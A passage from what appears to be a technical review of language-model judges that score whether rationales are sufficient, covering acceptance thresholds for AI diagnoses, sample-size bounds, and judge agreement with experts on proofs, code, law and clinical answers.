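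When the model is ready to submit, the system hides its reasoning and its diagnosis. The same model then reads the history, examination findings, test results and scans, and rates how sufficient they are for a diagnosis. The scale has five levels, from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient", worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The system reads the probability that the model assigns to each level, instead of asking it to write down a rating.

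These probabilities partly reflect a preference for certain options whatever the evidence. To correct for this, Qiu and colleagues also run the question with no evidence, using three kinds of placeholder text. The correction amounts to dividing each level's probability by its typical probability on the placeholders, then rescaling so that the five results add up to 1. The final score is their weighted average:

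score = 0 × p₁ + 0.25 × p₂ + 0.5 × p₃ + 0.75 × p₄ + 1 × p₅

In an invented example, the model gives the five levels probabilities of 5%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 40%, for an uncorrected score of 0.76. With no evidence, it gives them 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 40%. The last level, "Fully sufficient", gets 40% either way, so that 40% is little evidence about the patient. The correction lowers the score to 0.64.

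This method also solves the problem of ties. When the researchers asked the model to write a number between 0 and 1, more than 60% of cases got 1.0 or 0.95. A hospital that wanted to accept the top half would have had to choose among tied cases at random. The largest share it could accept while keeping 98% of accepted diagnoses correct varied from 40% to 60%, depending on the order of the tied cases. With the five-level method, all 551 cases had different scores, and that share was 59.5%. A lucky ordering of the ties did just as well, so part of the benefit is that the threshold is predictable.

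On the main dataset, which covers seven common acute conditions, 84.0% of all diagnoses were correct. In the half with the highest scores, 98.91% were correct, and only three of the 88 wrong diagnoses were in that half. Running the whole consultation five times and favouring cases where the diagnoses agreed gave the same accuracy but took about five times as much computation.

These figures measure whether the diagnosis was correct, not whether people considered the evidence sufficient. The score also doesn't measure whether the evidence supports the diagnosis submitted. For example, one patient had gallstones with an inflamed gallbladder, but the model diagnosed biliary colic, which is pain from gallstones without the inflammation. The evidence scored 0.853, high enough for automatic acceptance. In four further runs, the model got the diagnosis right. The high score may have been correct,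 since the evidence was enough for a diagnosis, but the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Hiding the reasoning stops a persuasive argument from inflating the score, but it also means the score can't reveal this kind of mistake.

### How many correct cases are enough

A threshold that works on a few cases may have been lucky. Before allowing automatic acceptance, Qiu and colleagues therefore require evidence that at least 95% of accepted diagnoses are correct. They take a set of labelled cases, fix the threshold so that the top half passes, and count the correct diagnoses among the accepted cases. They then calculate the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of the true pass rate, and allow automatic acceptance only if this bound is at least 95%:

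lower bound = [p + z²/2m − z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)] / (1 + z²/m)

Here m is the number of accepted cases, p is the share that are correct, and z is 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence. If every case is correct, p is 1 and the formula simplifies to m / (m + z²). For this to reach 0.95, m must be at least 19 × z², or 51.4. Even a perfect record therefore needs 52 accepted cases. Errors raise the requirement quickly:

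| Errors among accepted cases | Accepted cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 118 |
| 3 | 147 |

The Wilson bound is an approximation, and here it requires slightly too few cases. If the true pass rate were exactly 95%, 52 cases in a row would be correct 6.9% of the time (0.95⁵²), rather than the intended 5%. An exact calculation requires 59 correct cases in a row.

Qiu and colleagues simulated the rule 200 times for each dataset, each time using a random part of the data to decide whether to allow automatic acceptance and the rest to check the decision. The table shows the results for a single consultation per patient:

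| Dataset | Correct, all cases | Correct, top half | Simulations that allowed acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven acute conditions | 84.0% | 98.9% | 98% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 81.5% | 96.7% | 17.5% |
| Liver cancer, full records | 92.3% | 98.9% | 28% |
| Liver cancer, no imaging reports | 79.0% | 84.6% | 0% |
| Many specialties | 48.2% | 55.5% | 0% |

The abdominal pain cases usually failed to meet the standard, although their pass rate was above 95%. Each simulation had 150 accepted cases, which allows three errors, but a pass rate of 96.7% would produce about five. It would take roughly 460 accepted cases to show that such a rate is above 95%. For these patients, the protocol usually switched to running the consultation five times, which did meet the standard.

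The liver cancer records had only 60 accepted cases per simulation, so a single error was enough to fail. That caution seems justified, because every accepted patient had the more common of the two cancers, and searching the imaging reports for cancer terms was as accurate overall as the model.

In the dataset covering many specialties, no simulation allowed automatic acceptance, even after the researchers lowered the requirement to 90% and tried two stronger models as the doctor. No threshold could fix this, because the model was wrong about nearly half of the cases it scored highest.

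The researchers decided what share of patients to accept before looking at the results. When they instead searched the labelled cases for the threshold that would accept the most patients, the threshold they found met the standard much less often on new cases, because each threshold tried is another chance to meet the standard by luck.

Other methods control the error rate directly and let the share accepted vary. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. Human labels determine the threshold so that, with high confidence, the error rate among its verdicts stays below a chosen limit. Otherwise, the judge searches the web and, if that doesn't help, passes the case to a person. *SCOPE* (2026), which uses a similar method to compare pairs of responses, states the main condition for such guarantees: the labelled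 cases and the new ones must be exchangeable, roughly as if they came from the same pool in random order.

### Filtering rationales by sufficiency score

A threshold can also select rationales for training a model. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried this with cancer pathology reports in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*. Specialists had highlighted the words that showed where each cancer began, and the researchers used about 97,000 of these highlights as extra training examples for two classifiers.

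They scored each highlight with a version of the confidence measure for highlighted text in which high scores are good. They then removed highlights that scored 0.2 or less, or, in a stricter version, 0.817 or less. The table shows the average F1 score across the 69 cancer sites, with each site counting equally:

| Training data | Basic classifier | Extended classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.567 | 0.597 |
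| Reports and all highlights | 0.571 | 0.617 |
| Reports and highlights above 0.2 | 0.586 | 0.620 |
| Reports and highlights above 0.817 | 0.580 | 0.610 |
| Reports and as many extra reports | 0.611 | 0.625 |

The mild filter helped a little, but the strict one made the extended classifier worse than using no filter. Adding more reports worked better than every version with highlights. With fewer highlights, the results were erratic. When the researchers added 1,000 highlights for kidney cancer, filtering raised the basic classifier's F1 score for that cancer from 0.43 to 0.54. When they added 100 for thyroid cancer, the mild filter lowered the F1 score for that cancer from 0.23 to 0.05.

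One reason may be that the same threshold had a different effect on each cancer. The strict filter removed about 5% of the highlights for breast cancer but 30% for pancreatic cancer. Scores tended to be higher for cancers with more reports, which Metzner and colleagues attribute to the classifier's greater confidence about common cancers rather than to better highlights. A sufficiency judge could have the same problem if it gave higher scores to rationales on familiar topics, so its error rates are worth checking separately for each kind of question.

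### A procedure for setting the threshold

1. **Fix the standard.** Describe the reader, what the reader knows, and whether the rationale must prove the answer or only support it well enough. Decide how bad a missed gap is compared with a false alarm, or what share of passed rationales must be sufficient. Do this before anyone sees the scores.

2. **Label a local sample.** Have qualified people label rationales from the setting where the judge will work, without seeing its scores. If 10% are insufficient, a random sample of 500 will contain about 50 of them, and a measured detection rate of 80% could then really be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Adding cases that are likely to be insufficient narrows this range, but the enriched sample can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. Afrasyab added cases with missing information and chose them without looking at the judge's verdicts,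 since choosing cases by verdict would have distorted the detection rate.

3. **Set the threshold on part of the sample.** Count both kinds of error at each possible threshold and apply the costs from the first step, using the share of insufficient rationales expected in practice. If many scores are tied at the chosen threshold, decide in advance whether tied rationales pass.

4. **Test it on the rest.** Freeze the threshold, the prompt and the model, then measure both error rates on labelled cases that played no part in the choice. A minimum pass rate may need a large sample. In the invented batch, 97.3% of the rationales that pass at the higher threshold are sufficient, and 95.5% at the lower one. Both are above 95%, but showing this with the Wilson bound would take about 240 passed rationales for the higher threshold and about 4,600 for the lower. If the threshold fails, test the next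 one on newly labelled cases.

5. **Repeat when the judge or the material changes.** None of Fox and colleagues' thresholds carried over from their benchmark to real clinical notes. Qiu and colleagues found that a larger version of their scoring model gave more scores near the middle of the scale, so an old threshold would accept a different share of cases. Their pass rate also fell as the rarer liver cancer became more common among the patients. Between full tests, reviewers should keep reading a small random sample of the rationales that pass, because the flagged ones can't reveal what the judge is missing.

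## Agreement with human reviewers in mathematics, code and law

A threshold is only as reliable as the labels used to set it. If qualified people disagree about which rationales are insufficient, a judge's detection rate depends on whose labels we use.

Few studies have asked both people and language models whether a rationale is sufficient for its answer. Namazov and colleagues did so with extracts from European Court of Human Rights decisions, and *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did so with explanations of why an image is or isn't persuasive. Grading a mathematical proof is a similar task. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) checked whether proofs were complete, and *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether they deserved full marks. *Can LLMs Reason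 in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's legal reasoning with the Court's, which measures how thorough the model's reasoning is. The experts in *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labelled reasoning about programming tasks as correct or incorrect, which is the furthest of these tasks from judging sufficiency.

The table lists the most direct measures first:

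| Study | What reviewers judged | Sample | Agreement between people | Agreement of judges with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namazov and colleagues | Whether extracts are enough to infer a violation | 30 sets of extracts | Not measured (one expert) | Kappa −0.03 to 0.40 |
| Lee and colleagues | Whether the decision can be derived from the rationale | 10% of the training rationales | Kappa 0.996 | Kappa 0.992 |
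| Petrov and colleagues | Whether a solution is right and complete | 200 solutions | Not measured (no panel) | 93.5% accuracy, mostly against another model |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether a proof deserves full marks | 1,000 proofs | Not reported | Detection rate 82%, false-alarm rate 15% |
| Raina and colleagues | How thorough each step is, compared with the Court's | 30 pairs of texts | Alpha 0.09 | Rank correlation 0.16 to 0.33 |
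| Li and colleagues | Whether reasoning about code is correct | 732 items | Kappa 0.91 and 0.95 on two of the four datasets | Close to chance for three existing methods |

### Are the extracts enough to find a violation?

In the Human Rights Court study, the legal expert read 30 sets of extracts. Another lawyer and two automatic methods had each chosen one set from each of the ten cases. The expert applied the weaker form of sufficiency, marking a set sufficient if it contained "more or less all the necessary information" for inferring that the violation had occurred. Four legal experts had developed the instructions by labelling 12 pilot decisions and discussing their disagreements.

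Three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 27B, acted as judges. The prompt contained the relevant article of the human rights convention and the extracts, with instructions not to use outside legal knowledge. Llama agreed best with the expert, with a kappa of 0.40. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, so the true agreement could be anywhere from barely better than chance to quite good.

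Showing the judges the expert's verdicts on four other cases raised Gemma's kappa from −0.03 to 0.20 and lowered Llama's to 0.30. With so few documents, neither change is strong evidence that the examples helped or hurt. When the examples included a polished version of the expert's comments, Mixtral and Gemma had a kappa of 0.87 with each other but only about 0.2 with the expert, so their agreement with each other was a poor guide to their accuracy.

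The task should have been easier than judging ordinary rationales. The expert found 16 of the 20 machine-chosen sets neither supportive nor sufficient, and a judge could have detected most of these from their broken snippets, without identifying a missing premise. Current models may do better, but we would also need to know how often two lawyers agree. The closest evidence comes from a pilot in which the experts judged whether single extracts supported the outcome. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.73 for one method's extracts and 0.53 for the other's.

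The sample was small partly because expert review was expensive. Experts in the pilot needed about an hour per decision, and Namazov and colleagues put the cost of the expert work at thousands of euros.

### Near-perfect agreement on visual persuasion

Lee and colleagues report almost perfect agreement between GPT-5 and human reviewers. Three of the researchers read a sample of rationales and judged whether each was enough to derive the decision that an image was persuasive or unpersuasive. GPT-5 saw only the rationale and had to infer whether it supported the conclusion "persuasive", which is close to a re-derivation test with two possible answers.

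The rationales seem to have made this easy. Some of the published examples leak the answer, with phrases such as "The image fails to be persuasive because". A much simpler model, trained only to detect whether one text follows from another, also reached a kappa of 0.953.

The sample also probably contained very few insufficient rationales. All three people agreed on 99.7% of the items, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.996 only if the labels were split about evenly. Otherwise, chance agreement would be much higher and kappa lower. But GPT-5 later judged that 98% to 100% of rationales from the same training data supported their decisions. The even split therefore suggests that people were recording which decision the text pointed to, not whether the rationale was sufficient. If so, the kappa of 0.992 shows that GPT-5 can tell which decision a text supports, but is little evidence that it can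 detect a gap in a rationale.

In the same study, a judge was stricter than people on a different question, whether a rationale's claims matched the image. This concerns the truth of the premises. Human reviewers had a kappa of 0.68 with each other, but GPT-5's kappa with their majority verdict was only 0.15. For example, it accepted a reference to "security personnel" when the image showed people in ordinary clothes wearing badges. With clearer instructions, five worked examples and a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the kappa rose to 0.42.

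People rejected 29 of 300 new rationales, and the improved judge rejected 53. They disagreed on 42 rationales. The judge rejected 33 that people accepted, and it passed nine of the 29 that people rejected, almost a third. Lee and colleagues suggest using the judge as a screen, since people accepted 96% of the rationales it passed. That is a modest improvement on the 90% that people accepted overall.

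### Errors and justification gaps in proofs

Suppose two students have to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². One checks the claim for n = 1 to 5 and states that the pattern continues. Everything in this proof is true, but it has a justification gap because it gives no reason why the pattern should continue. The other student makes an error by writing that the nth odd number is 2n + 1, when it is 2n − 1.

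The distinction matters less in proofs than elsewhere. The dose rationale with the false premise is sufficient because its reader accepts the stated dosing rules. The reader of a proof accepts only the problem's assumptions and known results, and every other claim must follow from them. A false claim can't follow from true premises, so an error in a proof is also an unsupported step. Deciding whether a proof is correct is therefore close to deciding whether it is sufficient in the strict sense, except for how much routine detail it may omit.

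Petrov and colleagues try to settle that question in a prompt. They used 382 competition problems with known final answers, and a solution passed if its final answer was right and a judge found the reasoning complete. For the completeness check, the judge saw the problem and the solution. It was told not to assess overall correctness and to apply these rules:

| Tolerated | Makes the proof incomplete |
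|---|---|
| A small calculation mistake that is easy to fix | Calling a step trivial when it isn't obvious |
| A missed special case that is easy to settle | Omitting long algebra, even if the method is described |
| A skipped step that needs little reasoning | Generalising from a pattern without proving it |
| | Citing a theorem that doesn't exist or is hard to find |

The student who checked five cases would fail under these rules. The prompt is also unusually clear about background knowledge, since it allows a proof to cite any theorem well known enough to have something like a Wikipedia article.

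One instruction is to assume that the writer doesn't know how to derive any step they skip or call trivial, because they had been told not to skip steps. A judge that follows this instruction can't excuse a gap by filling it in. But the instruction conflicts with the tolerance for easy steps, so the judge has to decide which rule applies.

The 93.5% figure is weaker evidence that the prompt works than it seems. The researchers ran both checks with GPT-OSS-120B, an inexpensive open model, on 200 solutions and compared the results with GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether each proof was fully correct. They reviewed only the disagreements by hand, so they would not have noticed a gap that both models missed. The figure also combines wrongly passed solutions with wrongly rejected ones, and it covers the check of the final answer as well as the check for completeness.

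The judge may be unreliable. Petrov and colleagues had tried GPT-OSS-120B and other inexpensive models as judges of whole proofs, and found them either too inaccurate or biased towards certain models' writing. They expected the task to be easier when the final answer is known, which is plausible, but a correct answer may also make a judge more likely to overlook a gap.

Prompts that asked for shorter proofs lowered the pass rate for most models. The stronger of two such prompts reduced the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that passed both checks by 32 percentage points. Some of the failed solutions may have had wrong answers, but others probably omitted steps the judge considered necessary.

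### How well models grade proofs

Huang and colleagues tested judges on olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded out of seven, counting a proof as correct only if it received all seven points. GPT-5-mini judged each of 1,000 proofs once. It accepted 92% of the correct proofs and rejected about 66% of the others, a figure we calculated from the published scores. The models tested differed little in how many correct proofs they accepted, but a lot in how many faulty ones they detected.

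Their method has a judge check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, for at most seven checks, and reject the proof as soon as one check finds an error. This raised GPT-5-mini's detection rate to 82%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 8% to 15%. Its d′, which measures how well a judge separates good cases from bad ones, rose only from about 1.8 to 1.9, so much of the gain came from rejecting more proofs. Majority voting hardly helped, because one check that finds a subtle error is easily outvoted by several that miss it.

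The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the method. In Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues' *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), a 30-billion-parameter model judged 204 competition proofs with different prompts. With a general prompt, only 18% of the proofs it passed were correct according to the human graders. A stricter prompt written for proofs raised this to 58%, but the model then rejected 13% of the correct proofs.

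Training the model on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs also helped. With a third prompt, the share of passed proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. But on problems where a program could check the final answer, the share of passed solutions with the right answer hardly changed, from 60% to 63%. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge mainly learned to recognise the style of a bad proof, including missing justifications, rather than to follow the mathematics. If so, it would be useful for detecting careless gaps, but less useful against a proof that explains every easy step at length and hides the difficult one.

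Agreement with human graders can come from features unrelated to the argument. On another set of proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that accepted a proof only if it contained a line of three dashes and the problem did not contain the word "triangle". This rule matched 65% of the human labels, more than GPT-4.1 did. It worked because models often fail at geometry and because the strongest models in the set tended to separate sections with dashes.

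*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that an inexpensive model is good enough for pass-or-fail grading when it has a reference solution to compare the proof with. Mahdavi and colleagues, however, found that adding a marking scheme did little to improve the judging of proofs.

Judges and experts can agree on how many proofs fail but disagree about why. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graduate-level graph theory, the judge passed 82% of GPT-5's proofs and the experts passed 81%. Across all answers, though, the judge's kappa with individual experts was between 0.48 and 0.64. On one topic, the judge named incomplete reasoning as the main fault, while the experts named a different one. On another, the experts listed incomplete reasoning among the two main faults, but the judge didn't. A writer following the judge's comments could add detail to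 a proof that needed a different correction.

### Reasoning about code

Programming has some of the clearest human labels. Li and colleagues built CodeRQ-Bench, which contains 732 items from tasks such as writing code, summarising it and finding bugs. Each item includes the task, a model's reasoning and its final output. Three experts labelled the 391 items that the researchers added to existing data, and they agreed almost perfectly before discussing any differences. The experts had written the guidelines together and chose only between correct and incorrect.

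They used the benchmark to test three existing methods for evaluating reasoning. ReCEval splits the reasoning into premises and conclusions and tests whether the conclusions follow from the premises. SocREval has a model produce its own reference and compares the reasoning with it. CaSE scores each step and averages the scores. Together, the three methods misjudged 1,069 cases, passing faulty reasoning in 709 and rejecting correct reasoning in 360. If each method scored every item, they caught about 37% of the faulty reasoning and wrongly rejected about 34% of the correct reasoning, which is hardly better than guessing.

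The researchers had GPT-5.2 diagnose the misjudged cases and sort the diagnoses into five causes, allowing more than one cause per case. They reviewed 65 diagnoses by hand and considered 61 valid.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Share in which faulty reasoning passed |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | The method doesn't check claims against the code base or documentation | 85% |
| Ambiguity | The method overlooks that the task leaves something open | 77% |
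| Combining scores | One misjudged step decides the result, or a serious fault is averaged away | 25% |
| Own reference | The method compares the reasoning with its own, possibly mistaken, solution | 97% |
| Code not understood | The method misreads statements about code | 9% |

Ambiguity is the cause most closely related to missing reasoning. For example, suppose the task is to write a program that removes duplicates from a list, and the instructions don't mention the order of the remaining items. A rationale for using a method that scrambles the order is insufficient if it leaves out the premise that order doesn't matter, even if all its claims about the code are true.

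A method that checks a rationale against its own reference solution can also miss a gap in the rationale. If the solution relies on an unstated assumption that order doesn't matter, a rationale that omits this assumption will seem complete. By contrast, failing to look up evidence mainly affects judgments of truth.

Li and colleagues designed a new method, VERA, to address these problems. One model call scores the reasoning and can search the web to check its claims. Another looks for ambiguity and subtracts a penalty if the reasoning is too confident:

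final score = max(p + δ, 0)

Here p is the original score, between 0 and 1, and δ is the penalty, which is zero or negative. VERA's AUC was up to 0.26 higher than that of the existing methods. But the researchers designed VERA after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller on new tasks.

### Thoroughness in legal reasoning

Raina and colleagues studied longer and more complete arguments than the extracts in the earlier Human Rights Court study. GPT-5.4 read the facts of recent cases about freedom of expression and explained how the Court should rule. Three senior law students then compared its reasoning with the Court's. They rated four steps from 1 to 5: whether the state had interfered with free expression, and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was necessary. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the same reasoning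 under the same instructions.

The three judges agreed with each other on thoroughness more than the students did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share their own scoring pattern and can't replace human reviewers.

The students agreed more than their alpha of 0.09 suggests. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but most ratings were 4 or 5. Alpha, like kappa, can be low despite close agreement when ratings vary so little. The judges used more of the scale, so this affected their alpha less.

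The students' low alpha also limits how well any judge could match them. If a is the agreement between single raters, a standard formula for the average of three raters gives:

highest expected correlation = √(3a / (1 + 2a))

With an alpha of 0.09, even a judge that knew exactly what the students' ratings had in common would be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.48, assuming the students' errors were independent. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about 70% of that. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the judges misunderstood the legal reasoning or whether the students' fine distinctions were mostly noise. The judges and students did agree at a coarser level, as both gave the best ratings to the reasoning that followed an expert's step-by-step instructions.

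Judging whether a rationale is as thorough as the Court's is also different from judging whether it is sufficient. In a case about printouts sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted that the restriction was lawful because neither side disputed it. GPT-5.4 couldn't have given this reason because it hadn't seen the parties' submissions. A rationale might also be sufficient with far less discussion than the Court provided.

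Model judges can be stricter than people about missing detail when they have an official answer to compare against. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge checked answers to questions about statutes. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, but accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected were consistent with the official answer but less specific. The judges of clinical notes, by contrast, overlooked most omissions. An official answer probably makes omissions easier to notice, but it can't show which details the reader needs.

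Agreement may also depend on whether a person or a model wrote the text. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal exercises, the correlation between model-judge and human scores for reaching the correct result was 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.62 on those written by models. A model judge tested only on human-written solutions may therefore be less reliable when it grades model-written ones.

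### When the experts disagree

Experts can disagree about a missing premise. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners scored a Thai bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8. The answer reached the right conclusion but didn't mention Section 1023/1, the decisive legal provision. The examiner who gave it 1 wrote that the reasoning omitted the provision, while the one who gave it 7 considered the provision "implicit but not named".

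Both readings are reasonable. A lawyer who knows the provision can supply it and follow the argument, just as a pharmacist can fill the gap in the dose rationale. But an exam should test whether the candidate knows the provision, so an examiner has good reason not to supply it. The examiners seem to have disagreed more about what the candidate had to state than about what was on the page.

Three model judges gave the same answer 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiners' average was 5.3, so a study that compared judges with the average would count these scores as accurate, even though no examiner gave a score close to them. If 5 had been the pass mark, the judges would have agreed with two examiners and disagreed with the third, but their scores don't show which standard is right.

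Human reviewers are sometimes wrong, so some of a strong model's apparent false alarms are correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that experts had given full marks but models had rejected. Of the 20 they examined for GPT-5, nine contained a serious error or a skipped step that was hard to fill, and nine had minor faults. GPT-5's objections to the other two were nonsense. For a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense.

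However, this kind of review can make a judge look too good. The researchers didn't review proofs that both the experts and the model had accepted, where both may have missed the same gap. They also classified the objections after reading them, and a confident objection can be persuasive. A fairer check would have new experts grade a random sample of all the proofs without seeing anyone's verdict.

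Mistakes in the labels also limit how well a good judge can score. For one set of proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that human labels are right 90.4% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with them on only about 90% of the proofs. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 87.7%, which is hard to tell apart from the score a much better judge would get. A judge that agreed on 97% would have to reproduce many of the labellers' mistakes.

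To interpret a judge's agreement with people, we therefore need at least two people to review the same rationales independently. The visual question-answering study, which reported 83.3% agreement between its judge and human readers, also lacked such reviews. If the reviewers disagree, they should first discuss whether one of them missed something. If they still disagree, as the Thai examiners might, recording both verdicts is better than averaging them. The people who will use the judge can then decide whether a provision that is "implicit but not named" should pass, and add that rule to the instructions for both the reviewers and the judge.

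## Agreement with clinicians

A written rationale for a diagnosis usually has to meet only the weaker form of sufficiency, so two doctors can accept every finding in it and still disagree about whether the findings are enough. A direct test would give a model judge and several clinicians the same case, rationale and diagnosis, and ask them whether the rationale supports the diagnosis. Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) come closest in *CLExEval*. They had clinicians and model judges score the same clinical reasoning with the same scoring guide, but tested the judges only on outputs that the clinicians had failed. Most other evidence is about substitutes for sufficiency, such as whether an answer is complete, correct or open about missing information.

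### Clinical reasoning that experts had failed

Two licensed physicians and two senior medical interns scored the outputs of GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, on 40 rare cases. Each case came in five versions, from the full report to one without its main diagnostic clues. Two of the four raters scored each output on seven dimensions. The raters' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

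Two of the dimensions are close to sufficiency: how fully the output explains the link between the evidence and the diagnosis, and how well it considers alternative diagnoses. The lowest score on the second dimension is for a single diagnosis stated without justification.

Ajmal M. and colleagues collected 142 outputs that the clinicians had scored at 0.25 or less out of 1. They gave these to four language models acting as judges, along with the full case, the scoring guide and the correct diagnosis, and counted a score of 0.75 or more as approval. GPT-4o-mini approved 48% of these outputs, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 approved 57%, and Llama-3.1-8B approved 89%. HuatuoGPT approved all 138 for which it gave a valid score.

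GPT-4o-mini's average combines very different results for two kinds of failure. It approved only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses, but 97% of the outputs that had failed for their handling of alternatives. It could catch a wrong diagnosis just by comparing the output with the correct diagnosis in its prompt, but the prompt didn't list the alternatives that a doctor would have wanted to rule out in that case. The DeepSeek model approved 33% of the outputs that had failed for their handling of alternatives, so judges of similar quality can differ greatly on this kind of failure.

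Because the test set contained only failures, the study gives no false-alarm rate. Some of the failures were wrong diagnoses, but a rationale can be sufficient for a wrong diagnosis. This is a bigger problem than usual because the researchers had removed the best clues from many cases. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed 95% of the full cases correctly but only 32.5% of those with the most clues removed. The remaining evidence in such a case may point to a different disease, and a good rationale for that disease would have counted as a failure.

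The clinicians' scores fit this reading. The clinicians never scored GPT-4o-mini's explanations of its diagnoses below 0.50, even when the diagnosis was wrong. Ajmal M. and colleagues take this as a sign that fluent explanations can hide errors, which may also be true.

### Reviews that covered half of the comparison

In two other studies, clinicians read a model's reasoning but no model judged it, so the results don't show whether a model judge would have agreed with the clinicians. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. A language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logic, and a solver reaches the decision. One clinician compared VERDICT's rationales with those of two competing systems, using 16 patient-trial pairs for each.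 Against the first system, the clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale in 13 pairs and called three ties. Against the second, the clinician preferred it in 11 and called two ties. VERDICT also scored higher for covering the criteria that mattered to the decision.

The study reports agreement between a model panel and the clinician on patients' eligibility, not on rationales. Five GPT-5 judges decided whether each patient was eligible, and the clinician checked 32 of these decisions. Where the two disagreed, the clinician reconsidered after reading the panel's reasoning. Final agreement was 97% if cases the clinician called ambiguous count as agreement, and 81% if they count as half. These figures imply that the clinician ultimately agreed on 21 cases, called ten ambiguous and disagreed on one. The researchers say they wanted to resolve disagreements rather than collect a second independent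 opinion, so neither percentage measures how often a clinician working alone would have agreed.

VERDICT's mistakes also show that whether a rationale is sufficient can depend on unstated assumptions. On a second benchmark, VERDICT disagreed with the official labels on 59 patients. In 31 of these cases, it had understood the criteria correctly but treated unreported information differently from the people who made the labels. For example, suppose a trial excludes patients with liver disease and the record doesn't mention the liver. A rationale for accepting the patient is sufficient only if the missing information is taken to mean that the liver is healthy, rather than that nobody checked it.

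*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that diagnoses problems in pregnancy and childhood. An automatic judge compared each diagnosis with a reference diagnosis, without seeing the reasoning. Two clinicians then reviewed 35 cases, which the researchers had selected to include many failures. The clinicians could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. One accepted 33 of the verdicts and the other 26. They disputed only verdicts that had marked a diagnosis as wrong.

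The two clinicians gave the same reply on 28 of the 35 verdicts, but their kappa was only 0.30, partly because both accepted most verdicts. If disputing a verdict means that the clinician considered the diagnosis correct, we can infer each clinician's opinion of the diagnoses themselves. One would have passed 19 and the other 12. They still agree on 28, but the kappa is now 0.61. The clinicians' opinions are the same in both calculations, so the wording of the question on the form can by itself double the kappa.

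The clinicians also looked for critical information that the model had missed, which is closer to sufficiency. One flagged three cases and the other flagged one different case. They agreed that nothing critical was missing in the remaining 31 of the 35 cases, but their kappa was −0.045. With so few flags, we can't tell whether the clinicians had different standards or just noticed different things. We also can't use these labels to measure a judge's detection rate, because the clinicians didn't agree on any case that the judge should detect.

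### Complete answers and accurate answers

There is more evidence about completeness, although an answer can be complete without giving any reasons. DeLucia and colleagues call an answer to a patient incomplete if it omits information whose absence could lead to an unsafe decision or delay necessary care. Their judges were little better than chance at finding such answers. When judges and clinicians both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same main concern in only 25% of cases. Their concerns partly overlapped in 45% and were entirely different in 30%.

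On a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that the answer didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's criticism was that it didn't list warning signs or conditions that would make exercise dangerous, such as preeclampsia. Both labeled the answer incomplete, but fixing the omission the judge identified would not have added the warning the clinician wanted.

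A sufficiency judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose it marks the incomplete dose rationale insufficient because the text doesn't mention side effects. The verdict is correct, but the missing premise is how much to reduce the dose for poor kidney function. Tests of a judge should therefore check the gap it identifies as well as its verdict.

The percentages from DeLucia and colleagues should be treated with some caution, because GPT-5 Mini compared the explanations and was also one of the study's three judges. The researchers guided it with examples that two of them had labelled by hand, and also had it sort the disagreements. When only the judge called an answer incomplete, the usual reason was a detail that the clinician considered inessential. When only the clinician called an answer incomplete, the judge's explanation usually gave no sign that the judge had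 noticed the omission.

Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, measured completeness and accuracy on the same answers. They collected questions about eyes from YouTube comments and had four models answer them. Two other models judged the answers, and a third broke ties. A senior ophthalmologist and an ophthalmology resident then rated 640 of the answers by the same criteria. The researchers had chosen the sample so that the judge had marked about half of the answers inaccurate. The table shows the kappas:

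| | Judge and specialist | Judge and resident | Specialist and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Empathy | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

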